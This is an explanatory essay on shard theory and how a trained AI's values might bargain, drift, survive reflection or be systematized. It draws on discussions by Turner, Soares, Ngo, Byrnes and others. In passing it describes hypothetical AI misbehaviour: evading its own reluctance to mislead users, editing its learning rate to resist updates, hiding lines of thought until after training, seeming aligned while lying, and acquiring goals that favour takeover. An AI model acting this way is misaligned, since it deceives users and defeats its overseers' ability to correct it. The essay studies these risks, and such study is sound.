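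The economist John Harsanyi proved a related theorem in 1955. Suppose that each member of a group maximises expected utility, that the group as a whole does too, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Then the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. The theorem does not supply the weights, so all three outcomes are consistent with it. If the second shard's utility has a weight of 1, a weight of 1 on the first shard's produces the 9.75 split, about 0.35 produces the 8, and about 0.27 produces the 6.67. Turner's prediction that an agent's shards will merge into a single utility function therefore leaves open the weights, which determine most of what a shard would gain or lose.

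The agent may also never get a single utility function. Ngo drew on work by Scott Garrabrant, who argued that the result of bargaining need not obey the usual axioms of expected utility. The division of the 10 units is an example. If either shard gets everything, the other's utility is zero, so the product of their utilities is zero. But if the agent tosses a fair coin to decide which shard gets everything, their expected utilities are 5 and about 1.58, and the product is about 7.9. An agent that applied Nash's rule to this choice would therefore prefer the coin toss to either certain outcome. No maximiser of expected utility could do that, because it would value the toss at halfway between the two outcomes.

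The kind of agent that results depends largely on how often the shards bargain. If they bargain once and fix the weights permanently, they produce the maximiser that Turner describes, but if they bargain again over each choice, the agent remains something closer to Pope's coalition.

### Compromise without negotiation

Circuits can also reach a compromise without bargaining. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) represent a subagent as a set of probabilities over outcomes, assuming that an agent favours the outcomes it predicts. To combine subagents, they raise each subagent's probability for an outcome to a power that serves as its weight, multiply the results for each outcome, and rescale the products so that they add up to one. Many neural networks do something equivalent in their last layer, where contributions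 from different parts of the network add up to a score for each possible output.

Suppose one subagent gives a probability of 70 per cent to seeing friends on Saturday, 29.9 per cent to hiking and 0.1 per cent to reading. Another also gives 70 per cent to friends, but swaps the figures for hiking and reading. If we multiply their probabilities with equal weights, the combined agent sees friends with a probability of about 95 per cent. Multiplying nearly eliminates hiking and reading because each is strongly disfavoured by one subagent.

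In this model, a subagent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome. Each subagent has an expected utility of −0.62 on its own and −0.53 in the combination, so both are better off combined. If the agent averaged the two sets of probabilities instead, it would hike 15 per cent of the time and read 15 per cent of the time, and each subagent's expected utility would drop to −1.47. Averaging is equivalent to letting a randomly chosen subagent decide, and Lee and colleagues proved that it can never make some members better off without making another worse off. They proved that the same is true of multiplying when two subagents disagree and there are only two possible outcomes, but with three or more outcomes, multiplying can sometimes make some members better off without making any worse off.

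These gains depend on what the subagents would have done alone. The model assumes that a lone subagent picks outcomes at random according to its own probabilities, so the first one would see friends only 70 per cent of the time. If it could choose its favourite outcome, it would see them every time and have a utility of −0.36, which is better than the combination offers. The assumption is natural for a language model that samples its next word, but much less so for a planner that picks its best plan.

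The combined agent in this example reaches a sensible compromise although neither subagent represents an offer, predicts the other's response or makes a promise. This removes most of Ruthenis's difficulty, but it also removes any protection that bargaining would have given the subagents. Lee and colleagues constructed sets of subagents for which no choice of positive weights leaves every subagent better off. Unlike a person who keeps losing out in such a coalition, a circuit in a trained network can't leave, and it keeps whatever weight training gave it.

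## Which values survive when an agent resolves its conflicts?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment nonprofit, argued in October 2022 that an agent's strongest values will not necessarily fare best when it reflects, even if each circuit keeps the weight training gave it. He was responding to Turner's diamond story, in which the diamond shard grows strongest in training and then dominates the agent's final values. Soares thought the final values would depend heavily on how the agent settled its internal conflicts, and he saw no argument that it would settle them in favour of diamonds.

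### Conflicts that could go either way

Soares used human examples. Most people probably could not kill a hundred thousand others one after another, but people can still drop a nuclear bomb, because they care more about a stranger in front of them than about victims who are far away. Someone who notices this mismatch could become consistent by deciding to care about distant people as much as nearby ones. But she could also become consistent by deciding that her horror at killing face to face is an illusion created by proximity, and that nobody deserves more concern than she feels for the people under the bomb.

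In his other example, someone loves mocking an outgroup, a group she regards as opponents, but feels slightly uneasy about it. Her enjoyment is stronger than her unease, but we can't tell from that which will remain after she has thought about it. She might decide that the unease was her conscience and stop, or that it was timidity and carry on mocking more happily than before.

Reflective equilibrium raises a similar problem for philosophers, because when a principle conflicts with a judgment, either can give way. Critics object that the method therefore fails to determine which principles a person should adopt. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* replies that this objection assumes the matter can be settled without relying on anyone's judgments. That may satisfy someone asking whether the method can justify moral beliefs, but it doesn't help predict which values a particular agent will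 end up with. Joe Carlsmith has a related worry about people who define moral truth as whatever they would conclude on reflection. If the endpoint of an inquiry defines the right answer, very little seems to constrain the inquiry.

Soares expected an AI to have even more conflicts of this kind. He thought training would leave it with shards for glittering things, for stones cut in a certain style and for being near diamonds, besides any shard for diamonds themselves. These would rarely conflict in training, where a single stone satisfies all of them, but they would favor different uses of a galaxy. Turner agreed that a badly formed diamond shard was one of the main ways his story could fail. But he asked why the other shards would form in place of a diamond shard rather than alongside it.

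One commenter thought the human examples proved little because nothing trained people to care about others in general. At most, evolution trained them to look trustworthy to those they might cooperate with, so naturally their concern fades with distance. An AI deliberately trained to care about people might have fewer gaps. This is a fair point against the bomb example, but it depends on training that covers enough situations, and developers cannot train for all of them.

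The same discussion turned to whether people will keep having children as they become more intelligent and powerful. Evolution gave them separate desires, such as for sex and for their children's safety, rather than a single desire to spread their genes. One participant pointed out that richer and better-educated people tend to have fewer children, that contraception lets people have sex without reproducing, and that some people extend their dislike of suffering until they conclude that nobody should be born. Another replied that many people still want and have large families. Birth rates are weak evidence about the effects of reflection, because money and technology affect them too. But the people who conclude that nobody should be born are a good example of what worried Soares, because an impulse that evolved to protect children has led them to oppose having any.

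### Why a loud shard can lose

Turner thought a shard's strength was some evidence that it would last, since people are more likely to endorse something they often enjoy than something they don't. But he did not think strength in the shard's own context was enough. It also had to be active in many contexts, particularly when the agent was reflecting.

The woman's enjoyment of mocking is most active among like-minded friends. When she is alone and asks herself what sort of person she wants to be, her empathy and sense of fairness are more active and make her uneasy about it. Suppose, for illustration, that the enjoyment has a strength of 8 in company and 1 during reflection, while the unease has a strength of 2 in company and 4 during reflection. Someone who watched her at parties for a month would expect the enjoyment to prevail, but the unease would outweigh it by 4 to 1 when she reflected.

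Turner concluded that shards disappear for understandable reasons, such as direct conflict with other powerful shards that take part in reflection. He still considered Soares's worry unresolved and agreed that the process seemed sensitive in some ways.

Turner also distinguished this kind of conflict from competition over resources. A diamond-making shard and a staple-making shard both need energy and materials, but neither opposes the other's aim. The agent can satisfy both by using one sort of comet for staples and another for diamonds, with shares that depend on the shards' bargaining weights. It can't satisfy mocking and kindness this way, because kindness opposes the mocking itself. He therefore expected a value to be in more danger from shards that oppose its aim than from shards that only need the same materials, though he added that it might go some other way.

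His reply handles the mocking example better than the bomb example. If the woman's concern for people preserved itself as the diamond shard does, it would weigh against the decision to care less about them, since more people would die as a result. But the predicted deaths are of distant strangers, to whom her concern responds only weakly, so it would weigh little against the decision.

Even the mocking example is much easier to explain afterwards than to predict. If the woman had kept mocking, one could say that her enjoyment must have been active enough during reflection. To predict the result, someone would have to measure the strength of each shard while she was still reflecting. Turner acknowledged that the subject needed much more serious thought, and suggested a mathematical theory of value coalitions.

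### Values that become urges to plan around

Another commenter in the thread accepted that the shards involved in reflection decide the outcome, but thought there would be very few of them. On this view, an agent's final values are mostly an extension of the one or few shards most closely tied to its reflective thinking, rather than a weighted sum of all its shards.

The commenter has an urge to eat ice cream whenever some is in sight, but does not expect to conclude, after thinking everything through, that eating ice cream is morally valuable in itself. The urge affects behaviour, but the planner treats it as a quirk to work around, as the woman in Filan's example did when she put the Oreos out of reach.

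The commenter expected that many of the safety properties people hope to train into an AI would, like this urge, be relatively weak additions to its main cognition and have no influence on its planning. Suppose training has given an AI a reluctance to mislead its users that is active when it writes to them but not when it plans a long project. The planner might treat the reluctance as a known obstacle and arrange for another program to write the messages. The reluctance would be as strong as before whenever the AI wrote to users itself, but it would not be an endorsed value.

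This objection builds on Turner's own explanation. If very few shards are active in reflection, an agent could keep only three of its hundred values and still satisfy the continuity claim. The commenter thought that shards for doing science or seeking power would be especially well placed to survive, because they are tied to the planning that becomes reflective first.

The ice cream case also suggests how a minor value could last. Many people who would not call ice cream morally valuable still think a good life has room for such pleasures, so they plan to have some at the weekend. A broader value, enjoying life, is active during reflection and protects the urge for ice cream, even though the urge plays no part in the decision. A reluctance to mislead could last in the same way if the AI also cared broadly about the people it works with and understood the reluctance as part of that care.

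In *The alignment stability problem*, Seth Herd considered Turner's approach the best answer available but thought the area needed more work. Herd expected only an agent's most central goal to have this sort of stability. Even if a dominant shard can prevent sudden changes to itself, it does little to protect the agent's other goals and may not stop slow, subtle drift.

### Training the reflection itself

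In reply to Soares, another commenter proposed a remedy in line with Pope's view that reflection is one more context. Developers could put the AI in situations that make it reflect on its values and reward it when it concludes that it wants more diamonds. Credit assignment should then strengthen the diamond shard's influence during reflection, just as rewards in mazes strengthened its influence there. The commenter still wondered how far the maze training would already have carried over to reflection.

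The commenter also expected some self-reflection to happen during ordinary training. Shards that engage in it would steer the agent towards situations that strengthen them. This could help the diamond shard if it reflects early, but it would equally help any other shard that reflected first.

Developers who reward an AI's conclusion see only what it reports. If it writes that it has thought the matter over and still wants diamonds, the reward may strengthen its desire for diamonds or merely its habit of writing such reports. Another participant in the discussion proposed training a million AIs with slightly different rewards, studying which came closest to valuing diamonds, and using the findings to repeat the process. The proposer saw the same flaw in it, since the agents that seemed better might only be better liars. The plan would therefore need reliable tools for reading what goes on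 inside a network.

Developers also cannot cover in training every line of thought an AI might follow. *Value drift threat models* predicts that the first AI to think really dangerous thoughts will probably not realise that those thoughts threaten its values unless its training has prepared it to.

Which values survive also depends on how often an AI reflects. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) describes two risk factors for language models: a tendency to step back from a task in a way that involves considering how priorities might change, and unstable preferences. A model that never steps back may keep inconsistent values indefinitely, because it never has to choose between them. If it steps back often and its preferences are unstable, it has many chances to settle the same conflict differently.

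### What the theory leaves open

Soares was concerned with what happens once reflection begins. Charlie Steiner's *Shard theory alignment requires magic* added that the shards present at that point depend on many earlier choices that nobody knows how to make. Steiner used "magic" to mean steps that people need to remind themselves they don't know how to do.

One such choice is the curriculum, the series of tasks developers train the agent on. If the tasks are all simple, the agent can do well with heuristics that never refer to people. If they become hard too quickly, it may learn something that is better than nothing but not what anyone intended. Steiner compared this to teaching someone chess by having them play only against Stockfish, a program far too strong for them, and rewarding them for each capture, which would teach them to trade pieces but not to win.

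The moral content of the curriculum is also undecided, and each choice about it would produce different shards. Developers might reward the agent for kindness to individuals or to groups, over an hour or over a decade, and they would have to decide which answers to ethical dilemmas to reward.

The outcome also depends on when the agent locks in its values. In the story Steiner was examining, this happens once the agent can reflect. The agent may do it too early, fixing simple goals that nobody wants, or too late, after it has begun to exploit flaws in the reward. Steiner knew of no way to identify the right moment or to control the timing.

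Turner disliked the title because he thought readers would take it to mean that the theory needed miracles, and he suggested saying instead that it had many free parameters. He had listed many of the same open questions himself. But he doubted that the right level of difficulty was a narrow range with failure on either side, and he thought it quite plausible that value formation was robust, so that the obvious ways of training an agent would work. In that case, he said, the approach might succeed without further research, although nobody would yet have good reason to be very confident in it.

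Steiner asked how anyone would find out whether training is robust. Any process is robust only to some range of choices, and developers who think about the problem in the wrong terms may choose outside that range without noticing. Turner is right that a method can work before anyone knows that it will. But the values expected to survive depend on whether training is robust or fragile, and arguments about human values have not shown which it is.

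A third participant thought the danger was smaller because almost any humane values would be good enough, and because people who reflect keep changing their minds as they learn rather than locking in their values. Steiner replied that he used "lock-in" to mean whatever keeps an agent from sliding into maximising its reward, such as a person's decision to avoid heroin because she knows how strongly it would stimulate her brain's reward circuits. People manage this, but that does not show that trained agents will.

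### Learning where a value came from

An agent can also lose its reason to hold a value by learning how it acquired that value, even if no other value outweighs it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate this with someone who believes that baobabs are native to Australia, then learns that someone gave them a pill designed to make them believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but the person no longer has any reason to hold it.

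Evolutionary debunking arguments treat values in the same way. Natural selection favoured values that helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not those values were morally right. Debunkers conclude that our values are unjustified. Some philosophers apply this argument to all moral values and others only to some. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, for example, argue that the argument undermines egoism but leaves universal benevolence intact.

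In these arguments, a value's strength may even count against it. A parent's preference for her own children is among the strongest human values and also among the easiest to explain by evolution.

Dale and Saad worry that a capable AI might change its values in response to such arguments, whether or not they are sound. The arguments are about evolution, but an AI could reason the same way about its training, and it might have much better records of that. Turner's AI could learn that it cares about diamonds because its trainers put one at the end of every maze.

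Whether this discovery would matter depends on how the AI holds the value. If it believes that diamonds are objectively worth making, learning about the mazes removes its grounds for that belief. If it simply wants diamonds, it has no belief to undermine. A child who learns that a sugar-detecting circuit gave her a taste for juice can still enjoy it. Dale and Saad make a similar point about etiquette, which nobody tries to debunk because everyone accepts that our attitudes determine what is polite. The diamond shard in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* responds to predicted diamonds, not to reasons for wanting them, so it should be fairly safe from this kind of argument.

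Dismissing a value's origin as irrelevant would be less safe in an agent that wanted to act only on its endorsed values. Dale and Saad describe a person who believes that wasting food is always wrong, and suppose that moral truth consists in what people would conclude after reflecting with full information. If full information about evolution would lead her to drop the belief, then by that standard any evidence about evolution is evidence against it. An agent that asks which of its values it would keep after reflection is in much the same position, because it cannot dismiss a value's origin until it knows whether learning about that origin would change its mind.

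An argument against all of an agent's values at once may threaten them less than an argument against a few. Dale and Saad note that it can be reasonable to reject an argument that would overturn so much of what one believes. A narrower argument leaves the other values in place, and some of them may gain from it. Yet training produced all of an AI's shards, so the fact that a value came from training is no reason to favour one over another. The result would depend on which values' origins the agent chose to examine, and its shards influence that choice. For example, a shard for impartial benevolence might lead it to examine the origins of its loyalty to particular people but never those of its benevolence. Dale and Saad list selectively seeking out such arguments as a risk, under the name "value tampering".

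They doubt that developers could solve this problem through training. Removing the relevant facts from an AI's data would be very hard because they are scattered throughout it. An AI that noticed the gap might also infer that the missing arguments would justify changing its values. Training it to respond to every such argument would soon leave it misaligned, and they expect that training a highly capable system to ignore them all would fail. Training it to accept only the good ones could teach the wrong lesson. An AI that had learned to reject prejudice in favour of one's own species because it stems from tribal instincts might also reject special concern for friends and family, which may stem from the same instincts.

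The AI could also put off a line of thought until after training. Dale and Saad compare this to a child in a strict religious home who has doubts but does not pursue them until she is somewhere she can think freely. The same could happen under the proposal to reward an AI for reaching the right conclusion about diamonds, because the reward cannot act on thinking that the AI has put off.

### What a theory of survival would have to specify

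The commenter who raised the ice cream example wanted a theory of which shards survive reflection. Such a theory would predict how a given trained agent would resolve a conflict between its values. Soares's examples suggest what it would have to contain.

Predicting which values survive would require knowing how strong each shard is during reflection, measured separately from its strength in the situations that trained it. It would also require a rule for how the agent repairs an inconsistency. In the bomb example, we can know that the woman's concern is strong for people nearby and weak for people far away without knowing whether she will extend the strong response to distant people or the weak one to those nearby.

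The order in which an agent resolves its conflicts can matter as much as the strengths of its values. Suppose a man's kindness has a strength of 4, his enjoyment of mocking outsiders 3 and his loyalty to his own group 2. Kindness conflicts with both of the others, and in each conflict he drops the weaker side. If he first considers loyalty in the abstract, his enjoyment of mocking is inactive, so kindness outweighs loyalty by 4 to 2. When he later considers the mocking, kindness outweighs that too, by 4 to 3. But if he first considers the mocking, just after an evening with his friends, loyalty is active and supports it. Together they outweigh kindness by 5 to 4, so he drops kindness and keeps the other two.

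The man has the same shards with the same strengths in both cases, so no one could use a theory that left out the order to predict whether he ends up kind. For an AI, that order might depend on something as minor as which question a user asks first.

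## Can an agent protect its values before it can reflect well?

The man who lost his kindness could have kept it by waiting for a calmer day to think about mockery. If he had foreseen where his thoughts would go after an evening with his friends, his kindness would have given him a reason to wait. Shard theory relies heavily on this sort of foresight. In *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022), Soares objected that nothing would make reflection settle on diamonds. Turner responded by referring him to the passage in which the AI prevents its own value drift.

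There, the diamond shard counts against any plan that would weaken it, because the AI predicts that with a weaker shard it would make fewer diamonds. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, gives a human example in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023). If a supervillain threatened to blow up the moon, Byrnes could in principle make himself believe that "the moon" was a paper circle taped to his ceiling. He wouldn't, because he would judge that plan by his present values, which concern the actual moon. One commenter replied that people often fail to judge plans this way.

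The argument has three requirements. First, the value must be active while the agent judges the plan and must respond to what the plan would cause. Second, the agent must predict the effect correctly. Third, it must be able to act on the prediction, by refusing the plan or undoing the damage.

### Values that do not look ahead

The argument works best for desires about the distant future. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes imagines a man who has spent years leading a nuclear disarmament project. Someone offers him a drug that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is. He refuses because he wants to prevent a nuclear war, and the drug would make him stop trying. Byrnes expects advanced AIs to resist changes to their desires in the same way, as a very strong default.

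Many desires are less far-sighted. A commenter on the post described walking to work through a passage that smells terrible. The dislike is strong there, but it doesn't count against a plan to wear a mask that filters out the smell. In the commenter's view, desires that respond only to the present situation don't oppose their own removal either. An AI's reluctance to mislead people might likewise stop it from telling a particular lie but not from training the reluctance away. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, a later post by Byrnes, raises a related worry, that desires about consequences will in the long run squash motivations such as honesty and helpfulness.

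A value can also be inactive when it matters most. Garrett Baker's *Value drift threat models* (2023) points out that people care about fun, but when they write moral philosophy and must justify every thought to others, they often describe a world with little fun in it. An AI designing its successor might similarly leave out things it cares about at other times. Baker thought that if one big decision settled the fate of the universe, whoever made it would almost certainly leave out something they valued.

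One reader objected that some enormous decisions are easy. If an all-powerful being asks whether it should destroy everything, you only have to say no. Baker answered that this decision is easy because refusing leaves the other options open. It would be harder if the being offered to guarantee that humans will always exist, using a definition of "human" that seemed almost right. To judge that offer well, you would need to think of everything about people that the definition might have missed.

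### Changes that nobody plans

The prediction can fail even when the agent has the information it needs. In September 2022 Turner described Alice, an atheist who is dating a religious man named Rick. She has shards for making Rick happy and for having him like her, and converting would serve both. If she openly considered converting to please him, her other values would weigh against it. Instead she considers going to church, because it would be respectful and interesting, and because she could leave if she noticed herself being persuaded. She goes, and eventually converts.

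A commenter objected that if all of Alice's shards use the same world model, and it predicts that going to church will lead to conversion, her atheism should count against going just as it counts against converting. Turner guessed that some planning is subconscious, so a prediction made for one shard may never reach another, but he said he was confused about how this would work. If he is right, an active value may still not oppose a plan even when the agent has correctly predicted where the plan leads.

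Baker was more worried about changes that no part of the agent foresees. He thought that if someone suddenly made him superintelligent without taking care over his values, he would probably lose many of them, because they are closely tied to the way he thinks now. A smaller example is a pianist who studies harmony to play better, then finds that she can't hear her favourite pieces without analysing them and that they no longer move her. Her love of the pieces couldn't lead her to avoid this change, because she didn't foresee it. Baker noted that thinking alone can cause this kind of change, without further training.

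Baker thought that an AI might stop such a change if it noticed it happening, but it might also decide that the change was correct moral reasoning, as people now regard the change of mind that led them to condemn slavery. Or it might want to stop and be unable to, "like a superintelligent addict trying to quit heroin". Noticing a change once it has begun may therefore not be enough, because by then the values that would have opposed it may be too weak to do so, or the agent may have come to approve of it.

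### The gap before foresight

Training starts to change an agent's values long before the agent can predict such changes. Herd's *The alignment stability problem* describes why this is difficult for developers. The agent needs the right goals by the time it is self-aware enough to try to preserve them, but until then it can do little to protect them.

Turner's plan in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* allows for this gap. The trainers have to keep the AI valuing diamonds until it can manage its own value drift. They do this by putting a diamond near every reward, which also leaves less room for another concept to replace diamonds in the AI's values.

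This protection works only if what the AI learns early shapes what it learns later. One commenter on Turner's post suspected that this effect might be much weaker in larger networks. Each update changes a large network only slightly, and may strengthen everything in it that would have contributed to success, not just the shard that was already dominant. The commenter was very uncertain about this, partly because developers usually train larger networks on more data, which might restore the effect.

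People's values seem to survive a similar gap fairly well. Herd observed that most people who want to help others still want to after they gain or lose a religion, and change only their beliefs about how to do it. But people live for only a few decades, and they may keep such goals only because making others happy continues to feel rewarding. If so, human values stay stable partly because rewards keep renewing them, as they do the diamond shard.

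Herd once hoped that an AI of less than human intelligence might notice on its own that its goals compete for its time and that any of them could fail if its goals later changed. It would then commit to its priorities while they were still the ones its developers intended. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025), Herd no longer considered this likely by default. An AI has good reason to check which of its goals matter most before it binds its future self to a set of priorities. That check might lead it to reinterpret its goals, and it would then lock in the new interpretation.

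### Protection without reflection

Peli Grietzer, a writer on alignment, argued that much of what protects an agent's values does not depend on sophisticated reflection. He imagined a man who cares a lot about mathematics, studies it every evening and knows little about drugs. Someone persuades him to take ketamine before he studies. He studies terribly but enjoys himself, so credit assignment strengthens whatever led him to take the drug.

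That evening he also learns that ketamine ruins his studying. The next time he thinks of taking it, his world model predicts that he will do maths badly that evening, and his strong maths shard weighs against the plan. The new urge is weak because only one reward has strengthened it. Although that reward strengthened his urge to take ketamine, he ends up less inclined to take it before studying than he was at the start. One commenter concluded more generally that an agent can learn about consequences faster than reward changes its habits.

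This is a strong reply to the worry about the gap because it requires little self-knowledge. The man only has to learn what ketamine does to his mathematics, without any theory of how rewards change his values. A fairly simple agent could protect itself in the same way if it can connect its actions with their results. Grietzer suggested testing this in a simple game.

But this depends on whether the man learns to recognise the harm faster than he develops the urge for ketamine. Suppose, for illustration, that his maths shard pushes against anything that spoils his studying with a strength of 6, and each enjoyable evening adds 1 to the urge. If he recognises the harm after one evening, the maths shard outweighs the urge by 6 to 1. If he recognises it only after eight evenings, the urge has reached 8 and outweighs the maths shard. A single very large reward could have the same result. Turner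 thought the reward from cocaine was so strong that it produced an unusually strong shard, active in an unusually wide range of situations.

The harm also has to be one that the maths shard responds to. If a drug slowly made the man care less about his work but left its quality unchanged, each evening's mathematics would still look fine. To notice the harm, he would have to predict that he would eventually stop studying, and Grietzer's argument was meant to work without that kind of foresight. The pianist is in the same position because her playing keeps improving.

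In ordinary conflicts between shards, strong values are also better protected than weak ones. According to *Broad picture of human values*, a shard that others suppress too often will atrophy and die out. A child could lose her desire for lollipops this way if her concern for her teeth kept overruling it, even though she never decided to get rid of it.

### Refusing a change, or undoing it

An agent that foresees a change in its values still needs a way to prevent it. The simplest way is to avoid whatever would cause the change. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted, and he calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". This works for cigarettes because the danger is well known and easy to avoid.

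Turner described a more exotic defence, against a kidnapper who wants to corrupt your values by stimulating your brain's reward circuitry. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts you are having when the reward arrives, even if they don't match reality. So if you could thoroughly convince yourself that you were saving a puppy, the stimulation would make you more altruistic. Turner thought that people probably can't do this but that an AI might write a similar exception into its own learning process. A commenter pointed out that the agent would have to detach its thinking from reality at the moment of reward. That is practical only if the dangerous rewards are rare and predictable, and it would not protect against changes that do not come from reward.

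An AI that can edit itself has better options. In Turner's story, the AI could temporarily set its learning rate to zero, so that an update it expected to be harmful would not change it. Restoring an earlier copy of itself would work only while the AI still cared about diamonds, because after that it would have no reason to bring back a version that did.

### When should values stop changing?

An agent that could block every change to its values might still be unsafe, because it might protect values it should have outgrown. Byrnes discusses this problem for a future AI with one learning process that updates its beliefs and another that uses reward to update its desires. In people, for example, learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes only beliefs, while trying a new activity and loving it also creates a desire.

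The longer the second process runs, the more closely the AI's desires match its reward function, including the function's mistakes. If human approval is part of the reward, the AI may end up wanting to force people to approve, perhaps by kidnapping their families. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. Stopping the updates earlier avoids it but risks under-sculpting, in which the AI keeps whatever desires it had at the time, and Byrnes has no plan that avoids both. An under-sculpted AI's desires could depend on the order of its training, or even on the random numbers used to set it up.

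He does describe a way to protect a value selectively without foresight by the agent. On his account of compassion, the brain learns to recognise other people while they are physically present and stops updating what it has learned when they are absent. A woman who gains by harming a distant stranger therefore doesn't gradually learn to feel nothing for strangers. The same arrangement can preserve a mistake. Someone terrified of spiders may remain so after thousands of encounters with harmless ones, because the fear produces a reaction that seems to confirm it.

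People also welcome some changes to their desires, and often think they have become wiser with age. Byrnes takes this as evidence that even smart, self-aware agents need not resist every change. A commenter doubted that this conclusion applies to an AI far more intelligent than any person, since ordinary people may not pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them.

For an AI that can edit its own weights, the ability to act is the least doubtful of the three requirements. Correct prediction is the most doubtful during the gap, especially for slow changes and changes caused by the AI's own thinking. Developers can supply some of the missing foresight, and Turner suggested that they tell the AI about any danger it might have overlooked. But a warning would not make up for a value that is inactive or responds only to the present. An AI could accurately predict that a change would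 remove its reluctance to mislead people, and still go ahead because none of its active values weighed against the loss.

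## What is value systematization, and how could it displace trained values?

Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) defines value systematization as learning to represent one's earlier values as examples or special cases of other values that are simpler and apply more broadly. An AI might accept the loss of its reluctance to mislead people, for example, because it has found a simpler way to think about what it wants. Ngo considers systematization the most plausible way for advanced AIs to acquire broad, misaligned goals that would give them a reason to take over.

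The process can be harmless. Someone who hates seeing a river polluted, a wood cut down or a whale harpooned might come to think of herself as an environmentalist. She keeps all of those concerns and can also apply her new value to a wetland she has never heard of. But Ngo worries that some earlier values may lose their influence during systematization.

### Theories that absorb older theories

Ngo compares value systematization to the history of science, in which general theories came to explain narrower theories and scattered observations. Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity, and evolutionary theory explained most animal behaviours as examples of traits that help animals pass on their genes.

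Systematizing an older theory changes it. Newton's formulas still work for a thrown ball, but they are badly wrong near the speed of light. In the comments on his post, Ngo added that people before Darwin already thought organisms were well fitted to their environments, but their idea of fitness was mixed up with theology. Darwin's theory both explained and changed this idea.

The closest parallel to value systematization that Ngo could find in AI was grokking, and his shortest summary of the idea is "grokking values". In grokking, a neural network stops improving on its training data but later, with further training, becomes much better at handling new data. The standard explanation is that training favours simple solutions, which generalise well.

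The comparison with science has a limit, though. Astronomers could check relativity against the orbit of Mercury, which Newton's theory predicted slightly wrong. Someone who replaces several moral rules with one principle can check it only against her earlier values. If the principle and a rule disagree, she can't use a measurement to find out which is mistaken.

### Simplicity against conservatism

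Scientists want theories that are simple and fit the data. In value systematization, according to Ngo, an agent similarly balances simplicity against conservatism, his term for preserving its existing values and goals.

Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, but come to care mainly about maximising welfare. This gives them clear answers to questions that had none before, but they also have to accept some conclusions that most people find repugnant. Ngo therefore thinks the view appeals mostly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. Other changes preserve more of the original values, as when a child's desire to win games grows into an adult's desire for large achievements.

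The numbers in this example are invented, not Ngo's. Suppose a woman has five moral rules with a total complexity of 50 units. A single principle would have a complexity of only 15, but it contradicts 8 of the 100 moral verdicts she has reached so far. If each contradiction adds a penalty of *k* units, the principle's total is 15 + 8*k*. The principle is preferable to the five rules when 15 + 8*k* is less than 50, which means *k* is below 4.375.

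She could also add an exception to the principle. Suppose the exception adds 6 units and removes 5 of the 8 contradictions, so the total is 21 + 3*k*.

| Cost of each contradiction (*k*) | Five rules | Plain principle | Principle with exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 23 | 24 |
| 4 | 50 | 47 | 33 |
| 6 | 50 | 63 | 39 |
| 10 | 50 | 95 | 51 |

The plain principle is now best only when *k* is below 1.2, and the five rules are best only when *k* is above about 9.67. In between, the amended principle is best. It resembles the repairs that Pope's charity donor makes to utilitarianism.

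This count gives all 100 verdicts equal weight. If the 8 verdicts that the plain principle contradicts all concern honesty, she could keep the other 92 and still stop valuing honesty for its own sake. So even a fairly conservative agent can lose a particular value if that value rarely changes its decisions.

One commenter thought utilitarianism was only an attempted systematization, because it gives up far too much for simplicity. Ngo thinks people should neither fully systematize their values nor fully conserve them. He said finding the correct amount of systematization, if there is one, would require a theory of cognition and morality that we don't yet have.

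Another commenter questioned whether better moral judgment has to be simpler. As chess experts improve, their rules become more fine-grained and have more exceptions. Someone whose honesty conflicts with her kindness might likewise learn which should take priority in that kind of situation, without looking for a principle that underlies both. A third participant replied that chess does have one overriding principle, which is to win the game.

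Ngo also warned against inferring too much from human morality. People rarely feel an urge to systematize their taste in food, and he thought AIs might systematize their values much less than people do.

### How honesty becomes a tactic

In Ngo's example of a displaced value, a person strongly values honesty for its own sake. She then becomes a utilitarian, concludes that honesty is valuable only as a means, and starts lying whenever it is useful.

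At first, her honesty shard weighs against any plan that involves a lie, whatever the lie would achieve. Then she notices that telling the truth, keeping promises and being kind usually make people better off, and she decides that welfare was the point of all three. She now treats honesty as a strategy for promoting welfare. It usually works, so for months nobody notices a difference. Then her dying grandfather asks whether her brother has stopped drinking. He hasn't, but the truth would only distress her grandfather, so she says yes. A year earlier, she would have found that lie very hard to tell.

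Pope's charity donor starts from a similar point, but her shard against stealing makes her limit the utilitarian principle before she adopts it, whereas in Ngo's example the principle takes over. To survive as in Pope's account, honesty has to weigh against adopting the principle, which is harder than weighing against telling a lie.

A question in the comments suggests why honesty might not do this. The commenter pointed out that someone who follows strict rules won't tell one lie now for a 10 per cent chance of preventing 20 others, even though the lie would prevent two on average. Ngo still counts honesty as a value if people care about it intrinsically. But like other desires that don't take future consequences into account, honesty might not lead the woman to resist its removal, even if she predicted that becoming a utilitarian would lead her to tell more lies.

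Other commenters doubted that values like hers disappear. One argued that a simplified moral system is only a map of someone's values, and that the real values remain, so she will probably feel bad when she acts against them. Another said that many self-described hardcore utilitarians seem to have a confused verbal part that fights with their other parts and sometimes suppresses them. On these views, the woman might lie to her grandfather and lose sleep over it, because her honesty would still be present but no longer endorsed, like the ice cream urge. Her discomfort might eventually make her reconsider, but it wouldn't prevent the lie.

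### From acceptable values to influence

Ngo expects an AI to begin with values closely tied to whatever earned it reward. Its users would approve of some of these, such as honesty and obedience, but would approve of others, such as curiosity or gaining access to more tools, only in some contexts. Training would also reward some values by mistake, such as appearing trustworthy without deserving it. He expects the AI to behave acceptably at this stage, because extreme misbehaviour would conflict with many of its values.

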